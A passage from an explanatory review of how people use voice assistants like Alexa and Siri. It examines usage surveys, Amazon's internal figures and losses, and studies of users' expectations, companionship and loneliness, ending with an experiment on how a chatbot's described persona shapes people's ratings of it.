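| Use | United States | Britain (daily users) |
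|---|---|---|
| Checking the weather | 59% | 62% |
| Playing music | 51% | 67% |
| Quick answers or web searches | 47% | 44% |
| Timers and alarms | 40% | 49% |
| Controlling smart home devices | 19% | 28% |
| Shopping | 14% | 13% (with recipes) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the British one covers only people who use an assistant at least once a day, about 30% of adults, and they probably do more with it. Neither set of published results has a category for chatting or company, so the results would not show companionship even if it were common.

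Some journalists treated the American figures as evidence about the rebuilt assistants. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Are Just Alexa All Over Again* presented them as showing how people use Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri "now that they've gotten their AI upgrade", and concluded that little had changed. The data can't support this conclusion, because YouGov did not separate people who had a rebuilt assistant from people who did not. YouGov also collects its Profiles data continuously through rolling surveys, and it gave no field dates or sample size for the American results. Fortune (2024) reported that the rebuilt Alexa was still unfinished in November 2024 and that its deadline had reportedly slipped into 2025, so any answers about Alexa from before that November concern the old product. Siri's rebuilt version did not begin to reach the public until September 2026.

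Gizmodo also reported that people wanted better speech recognition rather than an assistant that could converse or complete multi-step tasks. But in YouGov's results, better recognition of speech and accents tied for first, at 30%, with the ability to answer more complex or conceptual questions, which is at least a step towards conversation.

In *People use smart assistants for weather, timers, and music*, Molla drew a similar conclusion about the upgrades. She also noted that her 2018 chart of the same activities, based on data from the software company Adobe, looked roughly the same. This comparison fits the stability in the logs, and it is more useful because it doesn't depend on knowing who had which version.

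When YouGov asked about problems, 27% of users in the United States complained that the assistant didn't understand their requests, 12% mentioned accuracy and 10% chose "not as smart as I expected", the only one of these complaints that mentions expectations. In Britain the figures were 32%, 11% and 13%, while 18% reported no particular difficulty. The question appears to have recorded only each person's main complaint, so more users may have been disappointed in the assistant's intelligence than these figures show, including some who chose "doesn't understand me". People who had given up on assistants would not have been among the users.

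### Where "98% tried Siri, 30% use it regularly" comes from

A June 2016 survey by Creative Strategies, a market research firm, found that 98% of iPhone owners had used Siri but only 30% used it regularly. Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) quoted these often-repeated figures in *What can I help you with?* to explain why they were studying infrequent users.

Business Insider's *Here's why people don't use Siri regularly* reported the firm's finding that 2% of American iPhone owners had never used Siri and 70% used it "only sometimes or rarely". The familiar figure of 30% for regular users appears to come from subtracting 70 from 100, not from counting people who described themselves as regular users. If so, it includes the 2% who had never tried Siri, and the share of more frequent users was 28%.

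Press reports described the 70% differently. Reisinger (2016), in *You're Embarrassed to Use Siri In Public, Aren't You?*, wrote that these people used Siri "sometimes", while Lifehacker's *Are You Too Embarrassed To Use Siri, Cortana Or Google Voice Commands* said "rarely". MacTrast's *Survey* reversed the result, reporting that over two-thirds used Siri regularly. Lifehacker's article also shows that the 500 people surveyed included Android owners, so the iPhone percentages are based on a smaller group.

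"Sometimes or rarely" is a wide category that could include a person who asks for directions every Saturday, which most people would call a regular habit. The survey supports the more modest claim that nearly everyone with an iPhone had tried Siri and most did not use it often. Android owners were similar, with 62% using Google's voice commands infrequently and 4% never using them. Use was infrequent partly because people were willing to talk to a phone only in some places. Among iPhone owners, 62% used Siri in the car and only 3% used it in public.

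A survey from Siri's first months was more favourable. The research firm Parks Associates questioned 482 iPhone 4S owners, and 87% used Siri at least once a month, according to Search Engine Land's *Survey* (2012). Parks Associates' *And Now for the Rest of the Siri Story* adds that 62% used it several times a week, 35% used it daily, and 55% gave it one of the top two scores on a seven-point satisfaction scale. These owners had recently bought the first phone with Siri, so they were probably keener on it than the average iPhone owner of 2016. Scheduling a meeting was still one of the functions they used least, although a few months later Apple's commercial showed Martin Scorsese moving his appointments around by voice.

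### Amazon's own figures

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Amazon could measure use directly, and some of its measurements became public in December 2021, when *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021) described internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021 that Bloomberg Businessweek had seen. Amazon disputed many of the figures as outdated or inaccurate. Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly spending billions of dollars to try to keep people* (2021) and the trade article *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* include more specific answers from the company. The weekly use figures come from Trusted Reviews' *Alexa, have you peaked?*, and Tech Monitor summarized the finding about three functions.

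| Finding in the documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|
| In some years, 15% to 25% of new users were inactive in their second week | The vast majority are still active a month after registering a device, and beyond |
| New users find half the features they will ever use within three hours | The research dates from 2016 and is no longer accurate |
| Weekly use: 56% of Echo Dot owners, 66% for the standard Echo, 74% for devices with a screen | Only the general objection to outdated or inaccurate figures |
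| Most owners use three voice functions: music, timers and lights | These are popular, but calls and messages, shopping, video and automated routines are also in frequent use |
| The smart speaker market has "passed its growth phase" and will grow 1.2% a year | Alexa's use is still growing, and tens of millions of people use it every day |

The first finding and Amazon's reply can both be true. If a quarter of new users are inactive in the second week, three-quarters are active, and a company could fairly call that the vast majority. Amazon didn't give its own percentage. The range also describes "some years", presumably the worse ones, and someone who ignores a speaker one week may use it again the next. Trusted Reviews suggested that possible causes included unwanted presents, impulse purchases and the novelty wearing off. An unwanted present isn't evidence of disappointment, because its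 owner may never have expected anything from it.

Amazon's objection to the three-hour figure is reasonable, because Alexa had far fewer functions in 2016. But the figure appeared in a planning document for 2019, so somebody at Amazon still thought it worth using three years later. Amazon also did not publish a newer number. Strata-gee's *End of the Smart Speaker Era?* quotes another detail from Bloomberg's report that also weakens the objection. According to a 2019 document, Amazon's efforts to add features had not raised engagement overall.

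Finding most of a product's uses quickly isn't necessarily a bad sign, since people also do this within the first three hours of owning a kettle. It was a problem here because Amazon had planned for people to keep finding new uses for Alexa and had more than 10,000 employees working on it.

The weekly figures are the hardest to interpret. Depending on the device, between a quarter and nearly half of owners did not use theirs in a given week, which is a lot for a product meant to become part of the household. But the Echo Dot is the cheapest model and may often be a second speaker in a spare room, so the owner of an idle Dot could still talk to another Echo every day. About 35% of the people in Trippas's sample had more than one Google Assistant device at home.

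Some people kept using an assistant for a long time. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome through long-term logs and found that use was interrupted and then resumed, but did not gradually decline. Music was the largest category of use, and informal talk was a small one. We can't tell from a single case how common this is, but it shows that a person can keep using an assistant for a long time while making simple requests.

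### Why heavy use still lost money

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. These figures come from internal documents described in a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. Two years earlier, the Journal had reported annual losses of more than $5 billion, as Fortune (2022) noted. *Amazon Is Gutting Its Voice Assistant Alexa* quotes a press report in which an employee expected a loss of about $10 billion for 2022.

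These sums cover the whole business, not Alexa alone. It also sells Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, and it spent more than $1 billion developing a home robot. The Kindle and Ring were profitable, according to the Journal, so the losses came from other products. The Journal treats the Echo as a major cause.

The Echo lost money because Amazon sold the speakers at or below cost, expecting owners to spend money through them later. Dave Limp, who then ran the business, told the Journal in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device". But people mostly used it for free features, such as alarms and weather reports. A former senior employee recalled, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer."

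People were expected to use voice assistants for shopping. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how often or how much they bought. Strata-gee cites a 2018 report by The Information, a technology news site, that 90% of people who tried buying something by voice never tried it again.

An internal Amazon accounting measure called "downstream impact" made the devices business's finances look better for years by crediting each device with an estimate of what its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's subscription scheme, both teams could claim part of the same subscription. Former employees told the Journal that the devices team tended to claim the top of the estimated range. Amazon replied that the division had built many profitable businesses,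 and that there was "no greater measure of success" than hundreds of millions of devices in use.

Amazon's $25 billion of losses show that customers didn't want to pay for what they did with the Echo, or at least that Amazon had found no way to charge them. The losses don't prove that customers didn't want the product. A cook who sets three timers an evening gets something useful from an Echo but brings Amazon no revenue. People kept using the speaker for tasks like this, while Amazon's business plan needed them to do other things.

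### A million proposals of marriage

The evidence so far suggests that people used assistants as household appliances. But Amazon also published figures that seemed to show affection. In its quarterly results of October 2016, Amazon (2016) quoted its founder, Jeff Bezos, calling Alexa perhaps the company's "most loved invention yet", with more than 250,000 marriage proposals so far. PhoneArena's *Alexa received over 1 million marriage proposals last year* gives a figure of over a million for 2017 alone, which it traces to Amazon through Business Insider.

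All makers together shipped 6.5 million smart speakers worldwide in 2016, according to figures from the research firm Kagan that Tech Monitor cites. Amazon's million proposals in 2017 would amount to roughly one for every six or seven of those speakers. The true rate for Alexa was probably lower, because the 6.5 million leaves out speakers sold in earlier years and during 2017. The measurement firm Verto put Alexa's American users at 2.6 million in May 2017, as Reisinger (2017) reported. That would mean about two proposals for every five users, but Amazon's million was not limited to the United States.

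Either way, proposals were a tiny part of what people said. At the 18 commands a day in Ammari's logs, a speaker used every other day would receive about 3,300 commands a year. One proposal for every six or seven speakers would then be about one request in 20,000.

Verto counted more than three times as many American users in May 2017 as in May 2016, and new owners are the most likely to try odd questions. The rise from 250,000 to a million therefore isn't evidence of growing affection either.

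The more serious problem is that Amazon's count doesn't distinguish jokes from sincere proposals. Alexa had a prepared refusal, which began "We're at pretty different places in our lives" and added that the user was on Earth and Alexa was in the cloud. This gave people a reason to propose once just to hear the reply, as they had done with Siri in 2011. PhoneArena thought the proposals were "mostly jokes", though it also mentioned an Echo owner whose review, perhaps also as a joke, called Alexa "a nearly perfect spouse".

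The count also doesn't show how many people proposed. Ten proposals could come from ten adults or from one child who liked the answer and kept asking. Trippas and colleagues could not tell household members apart in their own logs. To compare adults with children, Garg and Sengupta (2020) interviewed 18 families and collected their Google Home logs for *He Is Just Like Me*.

More detailed data could help distinguish some of the joking marriage proposals from the sincere ones. If someone proposed repeatedly over several months, usually alone and late at night, and also told Alexa about their day, they were probably not joking. Amazon presumably had such records, but the published number doesn't include this detail. In 2018, Toni Reid said that customers expressed loneliness to Alexa. Reid gave no figure, but the remark is better evidence of attachment than the million proposals because people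 have less reason to joke about being lonely.

### "Someone waiting for you at home"

Asking people how an assistant seems to them avoids some of these problems. The University of Portsmouth (2021) reported on a survey of about 500 people aged 18 to 55 who used Alexa, Siri or Google's speakers. Most used them for news, weather, music, looking things up, switching on lights or setting reminders. Respondents found the assistants useful and easy to use, but gave their highest ratings to "social presence", roughly the sense of being with someone. One participant said hello to Alexa after work and always got a reply. They knew Alexa was a machine, but still found it "nice to have someone waiting for you at home".

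This is a real finding about attachment even though the tasks were trivial, because people who ask only for the weather can still enjoy being answered.

The university's announcement went further, opening with the claim that millions of people are increasingly seeing their assistants as human and even as friends. A single survey of 500 people can't show an increase because it has no earlier measurement to compare with. A high rating for social presence is also not the same as friendship, since a good receptionist has plenty of social presence but most visitors don't consider them a friend. The lead researcher, Valentina Pitardi, attributed most of the effect to the voice, so the result is mainly about the assistant's manner.

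The journal received *Alexa, she's not human but…* (Pitardi and Marriott, 2021) in April 2020, so its survey concerned the older assistants, which gave prepared replies. Respondents who found the device more human also reported more enjoyment and trust. The survey can't show whether a human manner makes people like a product or whether people who already like a product describe it more warmly.

Google similarly reported from its own research that 53% of people who owned a voice-activated speaker said talking to it felt natural, and many of these compared it to talking to a friend. Several said "please" and "thank you" to it. Google was selling such speakers at the time, and the comparison again describes only how talking to the speaker felt. None of these surveys included questions that would distinguish a companion from a pleasant voice, such as whether people told the assistant things that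 mattered to them or would miss it if it were gone.

### The same timer, two different owners

Suppose two people each buy an Echo and, a year later, use it only to time pasta. One bought it as a kitchen timer and is delighted. The other had seen the commercials, tried to talk to Alexa for a week without success, and settled for timers. Their logs could be identical apart from that first week, but the second person has a large expectation gap (the difference between what a person expects of a product and what they then experience) and the first has none.

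For the first owner, setting a timer every evening is a sign of success, because the older design handled such requests very well and people tend to repeat what works. Trippas's participants, whose requests were nearly all simple, were mostly content: 85% were at least slightly satisfied with Google Assistant, although only 12% were extremely satisfied. But the sample included only people who still owned and used the product, and after years of use, their satisfaction may reflect expectations that had fallen long before.

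Not using an assistant is just as ambiguous. In YouGov's American data, 42% of those who didn't use one said they saw no need, while 19% cited privacy and 9% found the technology creepy. Someone who sees no need may never have believed the advertising, or may have believed it and not wanted what it offered. Others may have tried an assistant and found typing quicker. A researcher has to ask what these people had expected to tell them apart, and the same is true of the two owners with their pasta.

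## What interviews and studies in homes found about expectations

Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people who considered themselves regular users of a voice assistant. They asked them by phone or Skype to explain step by step what they used it for, and to say how it made them feel. Ten used Siri and five used Google Now, the forerunner of Google Assistant, including two who used both. The remaining person used Cortana, and had switched her phone to American settings to get it because Microsoft had not yet launched it in Britain. Nine were men and five were women, nearly all were British, and they had answered an open call sent by email and social media.

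Most participants used their assistant every day, and the rest used it a few times a week. Even so, all but three thought of it as an entertaining extra on the phone, and only one preferred it to other ways of getting things done.

### From a sentence to a keyword

People began by talking normally. They asked whether to take an umbrella or a coat, much like the question Apple used in 2011 to show that Siri understood context. When the reply didn't help, they tried again with fewer words, or more slowly, or in a different accent, until something worked. Viv, a researcher in her twenties, had found that the word "weather" was enough, whatever else she said. Allan, a doctoral student, spoke to Siri in whole sentences at home but cut them down to commands in the street.

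They learned which tasks to avoid in much the same way. They stopped asking for a task after an assistant had failed at it a few times (between two and six, for most people). Allan gave up on booking cinema tickets. He also gave up on follow-up questions, because when he asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Hardly anyone would let an assistant place a call, for fear of ringing someone they hadn't spoken to in years. They kept using assistants for weather, reminders, alarms and directions, much the same list that YouGov's surveys later produced.

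So some people's logs were full of simple requests because their more ambitious ones had failed. But people also made simple requests because a short command was all they wanted for some tasks. Graham, a consultant, liked Siri for appointments and alarms because each took four to seven steps by hand. Adam used it while cycling to work and Rob while driving.

The phrase "having a really bad PA" in the paper's title comes from Sarah, a magazine editor who worked at home with two small children. She also compared Siri to a bad boyfriend and had mostly stopped using it. Graham was at the other extreme. His mother wanted to know when he had arrived safely at his father's house, so he told Siri who his parents were, checked that their addresses were in his phone, and asked for a reminder to call her when he got there. He was pleased that this worked, but few people will prepare that much for one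 reminder.

### Norman's two gulfs

Luger and Sellen explain these difficulties with two ideas from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something done and knowing how to get the machine to do it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine is doing, or can do, and what the person can tell about it.

Dan, who used Google Now, ran into the gulf of execution because he had no idea what he could ask for. The range of possible requests was so broad that he felt lost, and he thought the product could at least have given him a few examples. Adam ran into the gulf of evaluation on his bicycle. He could dictate a reply to a message, but with the phone in his pocket he couldn't see how Siri had transcribed his words, so he didn't trust it to send them. A screen of buttons narrows both gulfs by showing the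 available actions and then the result, whereas people using voice alone have to guess what they can do and trust that the result is right.

The gap was smaller for people who knew something about computing, who expected less and forgave more. Rob, a data analyst, knew how hard speech recognition was, so he wasn't annoyed when his requests failed. People with less technical knowledge expected more at first and tended to blame themselves when a request failed. Most people, including some of the technical ones, could not say whether their assistant learned from them.

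### The promise in a joke

All but one of the 14 users had started by playing. They asked for jokes and songs, or looked for the funny replies that writers had hidden in the product. Play got people over the awkwardness of talking to a phone, and most went on to more practical uses. But Luger and Sellen argue that play also set a standard the rest of the product could not meet. Denise, an account manager, was surprised that Siri often failed to understand her, because "she nailed the jokes". Sarah, who thought Siri was hopeless at its job, once thanked it sarcastically after a useless answer and swore that it had replied just as sarcastically.

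The argument is plausible and fits what is known about who wrote those jokes and how, but it is an interpretation of what people remembered in interviews. Everyone except Andy, who worked in telecare and wanted Siri for his clients, had started by playing with their assistant, so there was almost nobody to compare them with.

Luger and Sellen make one comparison between products, Google Now and Siri. Google Now had much less of a persona. None of its users called it "he" or "she", and the researchers concluded that they had more accurate expectations of it. But only three people used Google Now alone, and the quotations in the paper don't support that conclusion for two of them. Dan felt let down, and Emily said the product had met neither her original high expectations nor the lower ones she adopted later, so an assistant without much character can evidently disappoint people too. The third,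 Rob, would probably have been realistic about anything that recognised speech.

Their advice to designers has four parts:

- Let people see how intelligent the system actually is, so that they can form a realistic idea of it.
- Reconsider what humour promises, and use playful exchanges to help people judge what the assistant can do.
- Convey abilities and limits during ordinary use, and not only at the moment when a request fails.
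- Design the feedback for people whose hands and eyes are busy, since a page of search results is no help to a cyclist.

Luger and Sellen did not build or test any of their suggestions. Their advice about humour is the most interesting because they don't recommend removing the jokes, which had drawn in most of the people they interviewed.

### People who had mostly stopped

Regular users are people for whom an assistant worked well enough to keep, so Cowan and colleagues looked for people who were not regular users. They recruited 20 people from a university, including 14 students. Eleven of the 20 no longer actively used Siri, and another five used it less than once a month. Each person first used Siri for six tasks, which the researchers chose partly from Apple's advertising and user guides. The tasks involved the weather, driving directions, a text message, the calories in their last meal,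 a reminder and a recipe. The next day, they discussed Siri for about an hour in groups of three to five.

Several of the people who had abandoned Siri were impressed by it, although a task often took more than one attempt. Most agreed that speech recognition had improved a lot since the first version. They had other reasons for not using it. Hands-free use often still required touching the screen, as when one person had to tap on the right John before Siri would send him a message. Siri opened Apple's maps when people wanted Google's. Using it in public was embarrassing, and one participant compared it to talking to a wall. Many also assumed that Apple kept everything they said and might profit from it, a worry that had not come up among Luger and Sellen's regular users.

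Only some of this is an expectation gap. The person who had to tap on John was disappointed because they had expected "hands-free" to mean they wouldn't need their hands. More modest advertising would have made no difference to someone who won't talk to a phone on a bus.

Siri's personality divided the groups. Some found it friendlier than giving orders to a phone. Others could tell it was scripted. One participant pointed out that the personality appeared only in answers to set questions, such as those about love or Apple. Another had switched Siri to Japanese and found it more polite and less inclined to joke. Nearly everyone in this study rated their technical skills as intermediate or advanced, so these observations fit Luger and Sellen's impression that technical people are harder to mislead. When discussing human assistants, participants said that Siri couldn't handle the delicate parts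 of scheduling a meeting and didn't remember what they had told it. One thought Apple should stop trying to make it like a person, because "a person can only do so much".

They were also more reluctant to trust Siri with personal relationships than with money. They considered health and banking details sensitive, but less so than contacts, a message to a partner or the announcement of a birth. This reluctance would make Siri harder to sell as a confidant, though part of the worry was that it would get the message wrong.

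### Mother's Day with the Kents

Interviews and focus groups rely on memory. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues recorded what people said to an Amazon Echo and to each other while they used it. Five households, three couples and two families with two children each, had an Echo for a month. Whenever a second device beside the Echo detected the word "Alexa", it saved the sound from the minute before and the minute after. This produced more than six hours of recordings with 883 requests.

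All the published excerpts come from one household, which the researchers call the Kents, about a week after the Echo arrived. The family is at dinner on Mother's Day, and Susan, the mother, wants to play a game of guessing songs from their opening seconds. She says "Alexa", waits for the Echo to respond, and asks for the game, and in between she tells her son to eat the orange food on his plate. Her husband, Carl, adds the green food and then the brown. He fits some of his remarks exactly into the pause after "Alexa", because everyone at the table has learned to expect it. Then they fall silent to let the Echo work. Nothing happens for five seconds, and their daughter Emma says that "she" didn't like that.

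Later, Susan asks Alexa to "set us a family quiz", and the Echo replies that it can't find the answer to the question it heard. Emma and then her brother Liam try slightly different versions and get similar replies. Nobody points out that they hadn't asked a question. They keep changing the words until Carl says "enable" instead of "set", and the Echo offers them a quiz.

Porcheron and colleagues conclude that using the Echo is not a conversation, and that "conversational interface" is the wrong name for such products. They argue that when people talk to each other, a reply helps to settle what the previous remark was. If Susan gave Carl an instruction and he answered as though it were a question, she could object, laugh, or accept that she had really been asking. The Kents instead treated the Echo's replies as signs of a fault and looked for a way round it. They were talking with one another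 and using the Echo as an appliance while they did so. The researchers therefore advise designers to think about requests and responses instead of conversations, and to write replies that help people work out what to try next.

How far one accepts this depends on how one defines conversation. The researchers work in conversation analysis, which studies how people build talk turn by turn and sets a demanding standard for what counts. By a looser standard, a clumsy exchange of questions and answers might qualify. The transcripts are good evidence on either definition because they show what the family did when a reply made no sense, and a family that expected conversation from the Echo would surely have been more puzzled. But one dinner can't show how common this was, and the researchers leave that question to later work.

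One of them, Stuart Reeves, had already published transcripts of his own attempts. *Some Conversational Challenges of Talking with Machines* describes how he and another person tested an Echo. They asked about the weather in Denver, but when the other person followed this with "what about next week", the Echo gave the forecast for Nottingham, where Reeves worked. It did better at first with a calendar entry, asking for the date and then the name of the event, and using both answers correctly. But it got the time wrong, and when Reeves said no and began to correct it, the Echo took the "no" as an answer and cancelled the entry.

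### Drawing a body for a loudspeaker

Emma called the Echo "she" while her family treated it as a faulty machine. Researchers at the University of Würzburg studied how people picture such a device. For *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body* (2022), they showed 60 people, nearly all students, an Amazon Echo Dot or a Google Home Mini. Participants could look at and touch the device but not use it or hear its voice. The researchers asked them to imagine that it had a body and gave them half an hour to draw it on a tablet or notebook computer.

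Thirty-two students drew a human, 13 drew a robot, and the other 15 drew animals, objects, abstract shapes or the speaker itself. They drew humans slightly more often for the Echo (18) than for the Google device (14). They tended to describe the Echo's figure as female, while the most common description of Google's was gender-neutral. This fits the names the companies had chosen, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers then showed seven of the pictures to 97 other students, who mostly recognised the humans and robots without knowing what the pictures were for.

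The instructions told everyone to imagine a body, so the experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that people probably think of a human or humanlike being when they use a smart device. Somebody asked to draw a body for a toaster might well give it arms and a face but still think of it as a toaster. The drawings do show which body comes to mind when people are asked for one, and only about half the participants chose a human one.

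Most participants had hardly ever used a voice assistant. This is listed as a weakness of the study, but it makes the findings more useful, because the participants could not have got these ideas from experience. The ideas must have come from news reports, hearsay or, presumably, advertising. The study also supports a pattern from the interviews, since participants who drew a human rated their interest in technology lowest, and those who drew an object, an abstract shape or the speaker itself rated theirs highest.

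### People who found company

Some Echo owners described the speaker as a friend or partner in their reviews. In *Alexa is my new BFF*, Purington and colleagues (2017) studied owners' reviews on Amazon and counted a reviewer as personifying the device if the review used the name Alexa or the words "she" or "her". Reviewers were more likely to personify it if they described more sociable exchanges, such as treating Alexa as a friend, or if they lived with others, according to a summary by Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*. Querci and Monsurrò (2021), in *Is it only about Partners and Servants?*, read 85 Echo reviews and found three roles for the speaker: partner, servant and affectionate caregiver. They looked only for positive roles, so their list leaves out how disappointed reviewers saw it.

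Longreads quotes a reviewer, from an article on Digg, who had broken up with a girlfriend and said that since getting Alexa they no longer felt lonely or wanted to go out with their friends. It isn't clear whether the part about friends was a joke. If it was sincere, the review describes both a comfort and a drawback. Reviews like this show that some owners feel this way, but not how many, because few owners write reviews and those who do probably feel more strongly than the rest.

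Calling a voice assistant "she" is also not a reliable sign of affection. Pradhan and colleagues studied seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and all seven called Alexa "she" at some point. One woman did so because saying "Alexa" to a visitor would wake the device.

Six of the seven lived alone. The researchers installed an Echo Dot in each home and taught people to use it, including how to chat with it. They interviewed everyone four times, used a daily automated phone call to ask what people had done with the device, and collected its logs. Several people found company in it. One woman, who said she had been married for a long time, liked having somebody say goodnight to her. She said goodnight to her neighbours in the lobby every evening, but once she was upstairs in her pyjamas there was nobody. Another woman called Alexa a "phantom friend".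 She recited the Lord's Prayer along with it because she sometimes forgot the next line, and while it talked she pictured the faces of relatives she missed.

These people knew what Alexa was. The woman with the phantom friend said in the same interview that it wasn't a real person. Another said she thought of it as a person while it was answering her and as an object when it was idle. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that people move between the two views depending on how the device responds, where they are in the house and whether they want company at that moment. They connect this with a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people see human qualities in things partly because they know human behaviour best and partly because they want social contact. Purington's finding about shared homes seems to point the other way, but the two studies measured different things.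 Families may say "she" because they talk about the device with each other, which people living alone have less reason to do.

The seven mostly wanted small things from Alexa. It was good at greetings, and several were delighted when it used their name. It was bad at chatting, the one feature meant for conversation, and trying to talk with it made people notice the machine. A man who tried the chat function complained that it asked him questions without listening to the answers, and decided that "companion" was the wrong word for it. A woman of 83 suspected that it said the same things to everybody, "and a conversation is supposed to be personal".

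### Eight weeks and "signs of life"

In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, a longer study of the same kind published in June 2026, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues gave an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb to 13 people in the American Midwest who lived alone and had never had such a device. Twelve were women, and the average age was 76. The researchers visited before and after, and checked in with everyone weekly for eight weeks.

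The voice assistant succeeded as a tool. Eleven of the 13 participants made it part of their daily routine, using it for grocery lists, medication alarms, weather and music. One appreciated being able to turn on a light by voice instead of walking into a chair in the dark. This took time, because they had to learn the right words. One participant lost a recurring alarm because she said "cancel" instead of "turn off".

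The voice assistant was much less successful as company. Twelve people reported no change in their sense of social connection. One had hoped for "more of a person feeling" and was less attracted to it than she had expected. The paper's title quotes someone who received a friendly personal greeting, wanted to reply, and found that the exchange was already over. But 12 people also valued what the researchers call a quiet presence. One described coming home, saying hello and hearing something back as "just signs of life".

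The participants also filled in a loneliness questionnaire before and after. It has three questions, each scored from one to three, and higher totals mean less loneliness. The average rose from 6.62 to 7.92 out of nine, so people reported being noticeably less lonely after eight weeks, although nearly all of them said the device had not changed their social connections. Tang and colleagues rightly don't claim that the device reduced loneliness. There was no comparison group, and somebody from a university had regularly been in touch to ask how things were going, which may have helped more than the Echo did.

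Some of the social benefit came from using the assistant with family or telling them about it. One woman had a dance party with her son and grandson, and another sang "The Wheels on the Bus" with her daughter. A father was proud to tell his children that he could use the assistant. Amazon had promised something similar in its more sentimental commercials.

Tang's and Pradhan's participants were more alike than the papers' titles suggest. People in both groups liked being greeted, found the conversation limited and knew they were talking to a machine. Pradhan and colleagues chose to analyse signs of companionship, so their paper mostly reports those. Tang and colleagues directly asked a harder question, whether the device helped with loneliness, and the answers were mostly negative. They also warn that their results may not apply to newer assistants built on large language models, because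 their Echo Dot worked by commands and lacked those assistants' abilities.

Some people came to see their assistant as less of a friend over time, and others as more of one. Cho and colleagues (2019) describe the first change in the title of their study of how people come to forget the assistants in their homes, *Once a Kind Friend is Now a Thing*. Two of the seven participants in Pradhan's study changed in this way. One of them, the man who gave up on the chat function, first called Alexa a companion and later called it a good object to have. Two others went the opposite way. They felt odd or silly talking to a machine at first, but by the third week one was exchanging good mornings with it and the other called it an invisible friend. Three weeks is short, and their friendship may have faded later.

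### Where the expectations came from

Measuring an expectation gap properly requires questioning the same people before and after they use a product. The table shows how close each study came to doing this.

| Study | People | Earlier experience | Evidence of what they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luger and Sellen | 14 | Regular use for at least a month | Memories, after use |
| Cowan and colleagues | 20 | Mostly lapsed or occasional Siri users | Memories, after use |
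| Porcheron and colleagues | 5 households | About a week with the Echo in the published excerpts | None collected |
| *Imagine this smart speaker to have a body* | 60 | Very little | Drawings and ratings, with no use afterwards |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 7 | None | First impressions, just after installation |
| Tang and colleagues | 13 | None | Memories, after eight weeks |

Only Pradhan and colleagues asked people about their first impressions at the time and then followed the same people, and their study had seven participants. The other studies mostly rely on memory, and someone who feels let down may remember having hoped for more than they did. Emily's account of her high expectations of Google Now could be accurate, but she gave it after she had been disappointed.

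The participants were also not typical of the public. All had volunteered, and Luger and Sellen spoke only to people who had kept using an assistant, which probably left out the most disappointed. Two of the studies used mostly students, and all of Tang's participants were white. In both studies of older people, the researchers supplied the device, set it up and helped with it, so these participants had an easier start than someone setting one up alone. These limits don't make what people said untrue, but they do mean that "12 of 13" shouldn't be read as a percentage of the public.

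None of these researchers established which advertisements their participants had seen, and high expectations have several other possible sources. Family members introduced five of Tang's participants to the technology. Films have shown talking computers for decades. Luger and Sellen suspect that the voice itself raises expectations, because people have spent their lives learning what to expect from someone who speaks to them. They also blame the assistants' jokes, which people heard only after they had the product. Advertising may have added to these expectations or only repeated them. Some of the older participants hoped for a companion even though they had never chosen to buy the device.

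Interviews can't separate these influences because each person is already affected by all of them. In an experiment, researchers can isolate at least one by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same assistant and comparing how they judge it.

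## Experiments on how a description changes the judgement of an assistant

Suppose an assistant's performance deserves 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. One user had expected a 4 and another a 2. Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how those expectations will affect the users' ratings.

According to contrast theory, people exaggerate the gap between a product and what they expected of it. Suppose two users try an assistant that merits a 3, one expecting a 4 and the other a 2. If each exaggerates the gap by half, the first rates the assistant 2.5 and the second rates it 3.5. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive towards what they expected. If each user closes half the gap, the ratings are reversed. The half is arbitrary, but the direction matters a lot to a company writing an advertisement, because a grand promise makes the same product look worse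 under contrast and better under assimilation.

### A toddler that books flights

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two theories by changing one sentence in their introduction to a travel bot. They told people who were about to use the bot that it was "modeled after" a certain character, and varied the character.

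They chose the characters using a theory from social psychology, which holds that people judge one another mainly on two scales. Warmth covers qualities such as good nature and sincerity, and competence covers intelligence, responsibility and skill. Fifty people rated each candidate character from 1 to 5 on both scales, and the researchers picked four:

- a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm)
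- a shrewd travel executive (competent and cold)
- a toddler (warm but not competent)
- an inexperienced teenager (neither)

A fifth group read no description.

Everyone then did the same task by text chat. They had to imagine flying alone from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, compare the options, and choose a hotel package and two flights. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, whom the researchers had hired online and trained to give neutral answers, often from templates. The workers used a small database of hotels and flights, and if a customer asked about something that wasn't in it, they said they didn't have the information.

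The workers did not know which description a customer had read. If they had known, a worker described as a toddler might have started to act like one. The researchers excluded thirteen customers who suspected that they were talking to a person, usually because of a typing mistake or a slow reply, which left 140.

Customers rated the bot's usability and warmth before and after the chat. Afterwards they also said how willing they were to keep using it (intention to adopt) and how likely they were to cooperate with it and help it. In a separate study, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and, without using the system, said how interested they were in trying it.

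| Average on a five-point scale | Low competence | High competence | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Intention to adopt, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
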